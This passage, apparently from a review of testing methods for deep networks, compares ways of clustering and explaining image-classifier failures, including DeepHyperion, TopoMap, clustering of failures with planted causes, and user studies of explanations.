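A cluster with eight images in one cell and two in another scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The researchers averaged the scores over all clusters, repeated the calculation with clusters and cells swapped, and kept the higher average. A result of 0.605 corresponds to every cluster being split 73 to 27 between two cells. This figure may overstate the overlap, because a cluster with only one example of a digit automatically scores 1.

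Neither method is clearly better at finding failures. In the sets that exposed a fault, 96% of TopoMap's images and 88% of DeepHyperion's revealed a fault. But because the clusters had been split by digit, these sets contained only about three images for TopoMap and four or five for DeepHyperion. In a test on six recognition networks, TopoMap was better at separating misread digits from correctly read ones on three networks, and DeepHyperion was better on the other three. On digits, at least, grouping images by features that people can name seems to make it only slightly harder to find failures.

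### Whether experts accept an explanation

People may understand a description and still not find it a convincing explanation. In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) showed software engineering researchers ten images of the digit 5 that a program had misclassified and, in a separate survey, ten positive film reviews that another program had classified as negative. They collected 48 completed questionnaires, 29 on digits and 19 on reviews.

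Each failure came with three possible explanations. One was high-level and listed DeepHyperion-style feature values, such as a digit's boldness or the number of negative words in a review. The other two, Integrated Gradients and LIME, were low-level and highlighted parts of the input. Integrated Gradients marks the individual pixels or words that influenced the program's answer, while LIME changes parts of the input to see which ones affect that answer. Participants could select any explanations that made sense to them, or none.

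| Explanation selected | Digits (290 answers) | Reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Across both surveys, participants rejected all three explanations in 28% of cases. The explanations worked better for reviews than for digits, perhaps because a word such as "stupid" has an obvious meaning by itself, unlike a dark pixel. For one image of a 5, 23 of the 29 participants chose Integrated Gradients, which had marked the pixels that made the top of the digit look like a 9, and only five chose the feature values. A feature such as boldness is easy to understand, but it doesn't by itself explain why a program would mistake a 5 for another digit.

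Participants judged single failures, and a feature value might be more convincing if a hundred failures shared it. They also judged only whether an explanation was plausible, so an expert could accept one that sounds right when the program failed for another reason.

### Clusters of failures with a known cause

To measure whether a cluster gathers failures with the same cause, researchers have to know the cause. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, therefore created failures with known causes. They took images that six automotive networks had handled correctly, in tasks such as detecting a drowsy driver or predicting the steering angle, and altered the images until the networks failed. They used nine alterations, including blur, darkness, sunglasses and a hand in front of the face. They then mixed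 the altered images with ordinary failures and clustered them with 99 combinations of methods.

A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images with the same planted cause, so a cluster of 20 images, 18 of them blurred, has a purity of 90%. A cause counts as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. One of the best combinations extracted features with the object-recognition network VGG-16, compressed them with UMAP, which keeps similar images together, and grouped the images with DBSCAN, which forms clusters wherever images lie close together. Its clusters had an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes. Attaoui and colleagues report that the best combinations also work when a cause affects fewer than 10% of the failures.

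The features mattered more than the clustering algorithm. K-means also reached a purity of 93.2% with VGG-16's features. But purity fell sharply when the researchers first retrained such networks on ordinary images from the task, probably because the networks lost features that could detect the unusual alterations. Heatmaps of what influenced the failing network also worked less well. Two blurred faces may produce different heatmaps if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes, even though the blur caused both failures.

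Engineers still have to look at the clusters and name the causes. Attaoui and colleagues cite their earlier user study, in which five random images per cluster were enough. At 94% purity, at least four of five random images will show the cause about 97% of the time. At 60% purity, this happens only about a third of the time. Pure clusters should therefore be much easier to understand, as long as the cause is visible.

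The planted causes were all easy to see. Real failures can have subtler causes, such as a shadow across part of a face, and Attaoui and colleagues point out that people may not agree on what such images have in common. The high purity shows that clustering can group failures that share one obvious cause. It's weaker evidence that clustering can group failures whose cause nobody knows in advance, which are the ones an engineer most needs to understand.

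### Describing failures nobody planted

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, studied naturally occurring failures on ImageNet. They took features from a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because people find such features easier to interpret. For each class, their program searched for a feature value that separates images with high error rates from images with low ones.

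For purses, the model under test was wrong on 31% of the images. The error rate rose to 42% among images where a feature that seems to respond to buckles was weak, and these images accounted for 64% of all the errors. If the class has 1,300 images, this means about 257 errors among the 615 images where the feature was weak, and 144 among the other 685. A developer could respond by collecting more photographs of purses without buckles.

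To find out whether people understand such features, the researchers showed 312 crowd workers 1,200 visualisations. Each contained the images that activate a feature most, heatmaps of the responsible regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. For almost every feature, five workers wrote a description and rated how easy this was and how confident they felt. Both average ratings were above the middle of the scale for more than 800 features. But people can be confident and still be wrong, as in the study by Colin and colleagues.

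Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners, who each examined two groups of images and the features linked to errors in them. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and 10 could for both. The task may be harder than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the first group from cases that crowd workers found easy. Some of the practitioners who struggled had features that responded to two unrelated things, such as sky and wires. Others couldn't see how an image's appearance related to the strength of the feature. They wanted more than five examples, which suggests that five can be too few when the cause is less obvious.

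Several practitioners noticed that the model relied on irrelevant details. One saw that a feature linked to seat belts seemed to respond to hair, and another wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training data had green backgrounds. These are useful hypotheses, but the error rates only show that a feature and the errors occur together. Purses without buckles, for example, may also be smaller or photographed from further away. To test the buckle explanation, a developer could cover the buckles in photographs that the model gets right and see whether it then fails.

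### When a person has to check

If a tester only wants to decide which images to label or inspect next, nobody has to understand the clusters. It is enough that an algorithm can recognise new members of a cluster, which an accurate assessor network shows. But the network's accuracy does not show where the model fails, so the tester should rank the clusters by failure rate on one half of the labelled images and check those rates on the other half. If the model fails on 40% of a cluster's images in the first half and 38% in the second, the cluster is useful even if its images seem to have nothing in common.

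Retraining can also work without a description of what the images in a cluster share. Two earlier tools by members of Attaoui's team, HUDD and SAFE, select new images that resemble a cluster of failures. Engineers give each new image its correct label, and the tool retrains the network on them.

A human check is necessary when somebody will act on a description. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that detects whether a car seat is occupied and fails when a child seat holds a bag. An engineer who recognises this can judge how often it will happen and how dangerous it is, and might add a radar sensor. The right decision depends on whether the bag actually causes the failure, so high accuracy from the assessor is not enough.

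The check should have two steps. First, people try to pick out new members of a cluster using only a description, as in the describability test of Laina and colleagues. Then developers collect new images that match the description and measure how often the model fails on them.

A description can help people pick out new members of a cluster even if it misses the reason the model fails on them. Suppose a cluster consists mostly of horses on dark backgrounds, few horses appear in other clusters, and the model fails because of the darkness. People given the description "horses" would pick out new members quite accurately. But if developers then collected photographs of horses in daylight, the model would recognise most of them and would still fail on dark photographs of deer and dogs.
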